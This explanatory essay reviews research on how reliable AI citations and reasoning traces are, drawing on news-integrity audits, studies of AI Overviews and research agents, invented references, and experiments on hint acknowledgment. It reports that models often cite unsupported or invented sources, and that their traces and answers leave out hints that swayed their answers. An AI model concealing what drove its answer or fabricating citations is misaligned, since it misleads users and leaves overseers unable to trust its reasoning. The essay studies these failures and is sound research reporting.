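The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), an association of public broadcasters, published a study led by the BBC. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%.

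Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem. The EBU and BBC report significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers and in fewer than 25% of each other assistant's. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. These figures can't be compared directly with citation recall, because one bad attribution could put a whole answer among the 31% with significant sourcing issues.

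The assistants also seem to have improved. The share of answers to BBC news questions with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

### Audits of AI Overviews and research agents in 2026

Agnoli and colleagues gave Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for which doctors had written marking criteria. Google produced an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. A program called HallOumi compared each cited statement with its sources and classified 47.1% as supported. People who checked 100 of the statements were more lenient than HallOumi. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 56.7% of the statements were supported, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

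That percentage leaves out factual statements without a citation, which made up another 20.8% of everything in the Overviews. Counting them as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues would, gives a citation recall of about 40%. That recall is lower than the 2023 average, but the questions were longer and harder than most searches, so it doesn't show that citations have got worse. Agnoli and colleagues mention an audit of simpler, non-medical questions that found only 11% of claims in AI Overviews unsupported.

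Overviews whose statements matched their sources did not score better on the doctors' criteria (ρ = 0.01), and Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. Trusting an Overview because it had citations would therefore not have led readers to better answers. But 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, which checking statements against their sources would not detect. Where doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of Overviews made at least one. A better test would be to check whether these claims had less support from their sources than other claims did.

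Research agents, which search many pages and write a report with citations, have similar problems. The 39% to 77% range comes from *Cited but Not Verified*, an audit in which Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on 130 questions. The researchers checked whether each link opened, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. A language model made the last two judgments. The table shows seven of the models.

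| Model | Link worked | Page was on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who opens a link and glances at the page will usually find it relevant, and may stop there. But GPT-5.4's cited pages were relevant to almost twice as many claims as they supported. Newer models weren't consistently better, since support fell from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

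More searching seemed to make an agent's claims less likely to be supported. As Onweller and colleagues raised an agent's limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models had too much information to combine accurately.

Their scoring may explain part of the drop. They checked each claim against one page at a time, so the sentence about the heart and cholesterol would fail against page A and again against page B, although Liu and colleagues would count both citations. Agents that read more pages probably write more sentences that need more than one page to support them. The audit also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not have been meant to cover them all.

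Results from other tests vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Readers therefore can't learn much from a single percentage unless they know what the test counted.

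In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where citation errors arise in three open-source research systems. Each system divides the work among several agents, which pass notes to one another. Agents that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in at most 15% of sentences, while an agent that summarised all the pages from a search made mistakes in 62%.

In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembled the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its notes did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting the page a fact came from. So a claim that the cited page does not support may be supported by another page the system read. The study used only 20 research questions, and its automated labels matched people's labels for 76% of the 50 sentences checked.

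### Real pages that are poor sources

A cited page can support a claim and still be an unreliable source. Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews with Google's top five ordinary results for the same questions. The Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic health systems and government services. The pages they cited scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, such as whether the page disclosed its funding, but the differences were small.

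Some of the sources that AI models cite are also AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited the citations that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave for questions about politics, health and the environment. Just 35 websites accounted for 24.7% of the AI-generated source content in its sample. An AI-generated page can repeat an error that models commonly make, and a reader who checks the link may take it for independent confirmation.

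*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out that if the quality of a source has little to do with whether claims match it, choosing better sources cannot make citations more accurate.

### Invented references

Models that write references from memory often invent them. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for lists of 10, 20 or 30 papers in 40 fields of computer science, and searched for each title in academic databases and on the web. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. References with later publication dates were more often invalid, at 28% for those dated 2000 and 99% for those dated 2025.

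This test was hard because the models had to fill a quota. Switching on web search for some requests made no consistent difference, but the researchers warn that the setting may not have activated the companies' own search tools. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of cardiology questions, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented 17% of its references, and every invented one came after the eleventh in the list. *Trust, truth and transparency* examined 1,249 references about surgery from nine chatbots and found that Grok 3 had invented 34% of its references.

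Asking a model whether a reference exists is a poor check. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references to classify. On average, the models were right 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Some invented references reach published papers. Xu and colleagues analysed 56,381 papers from eight leading computer science conferences and confirmed at least one invalid reference in 604 of them, or 1.07%. The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. AI is a plausible cause of the rise, but people and ordinary software also make such errors. For example, one wrong title appeared in 16 papers, probably because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

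Fake references are rarer in biomedical papers, but their rate has risen faster. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an audit in The Lancet that found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 of 2.5 million papers, or about 0.11%. The rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023.

Invented references can spread even if they are rare, because few people check them thoroughly. Xu and colleagues surveyed 30 reviewers, and 77% said they did not check references thoroughly.

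### Did the model use the page it cites?

A cited page can support a claim that the model took from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also influenced the statement. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" and then cite a retrieved page that supports it.

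To test whether a model relied on a passage, an experimenter can remove it and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that passage. But removal can miss reliance, because if one page giving the answer "Berlin" is removed, the model may find it on another. Changing the passage is often more informative. Suppose every page is changed to say "Bonn". If the model answers "Bonn", it is using the pages, and if it still answers "Berlin", it is probably using its memory. Eisenstein and colleagues made this kind of change when they replaced Winston Churchill with Patti Smith.

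Wallat and colleagues list altering the passage as one test of a faithful citation, but they ran a different one. They used Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added only those phrases to other passages. The model then cited 12% of the random passages, 57% of the relevant passages it had not cited before, and 55% of the passages it had cited for something else.

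The model cited up to 57% of the altered passages. The researchers conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but they did not measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. A passage on the right topic may also look like a reasonable source once it contains the right phrase. The experiment shows that one model sometimes cited a passage for matching words, but not how often it does so in normal use.

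### Do models mention what changed their answer?

Researchers can test reasoning in a similar way. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't change, the model didn't depend on the missing or altered steps. Answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

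Another test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's reasoning trace mentions it. Suppose a model chooses A on a multiple-choice question without a hint. The experimenter asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. If the trace gives reasons for C without mentioning the professor, it omits what apparently changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of such switches in which the trace mentions the hint.

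In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Young then tested 12 models that their developers had released for others to run. These models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that switched to the hinted option. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict it well.

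These rates depend heavily on the method used to judge the traces. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a method that searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
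| The question's data include an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The keyword method counted any trace with a suitable phrase, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model could mention the professor in its trace and then present the answer as its own conclusion. DeepSeek R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that models have become more faithful.

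Readers of the final answer learn even less. Young searched the traces and the answers for keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, found that in 55.4% of cases the acknowledgment appeared in the trace but not in the answer. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but some answers may omit the hint because they are short. Young did not test the summaries that several products show in place of traces, so it is unclear how often they would keep the acknowledgment.

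All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, and many were blatant. Models may acknowledge harmless-looking influences less often. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Can an unfaithful explanation still be a good argument?

One reply to these findings is that readers want to know whether an answer is true, not how the model reached it. As Fok and Weld argue, the value of an explanation then depends on whether the reader can check it. Suppose a model says 391 is not prime because 17 × 23 = 391. Even if the model remembered the answer and worked out the factors afterwards, a reader can prove the answer correct by doing the multiplication.

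The same reply applies to quotations. If a film's official credits list a director, a reader who finds the name there has good evidence, even if the model could have produced the name without them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends that research agents link each important claim to specific evidence that people can check easily. A full record of the agent's actions would not be enough. The links would help readers even if the agent's account of its thinking did not reflect how it reached its answer.

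Checking the cited facts helps less when the evidence doesn't settle the question and someone had to choose which facts to present. A model that chose an answer because a professor favored it could defend it with five true facts and omit three that point the other way. The reader can verify all five and still end up with the wrong answer.

Selecting sources causes the same problem. Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are true. A system that looks up each claim and reports the first good page it finds might get a supporting page for 72 of the true claims and 2 of the false ones. A claim with a supporting page would then be true 97% of the time. Another system might keep searching until it finds a page that agrees, and succeed for all 80 true claims and 12 of the false ones. Its supported claims would be true only 87% of the time, even though every citation is correct. So even a reader who cares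 only about whether a claim is true can benefit from knowing how the system found its source.

The reply fails when readers can't check the steps. Wallat and colleagues make this point about law and medicine, where the documents are often too complex for a simple check. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, one error doctors anticipated was advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. A patient might find a fluent argument for that schedule convincing but couldn't test its premises. The patient would be trusting the model, and couldn't tell from an unfaithful argument whether the model's actual method was reliable. A faithful argument might not help the patient either, but it would let a doctor see what the advice was based on.
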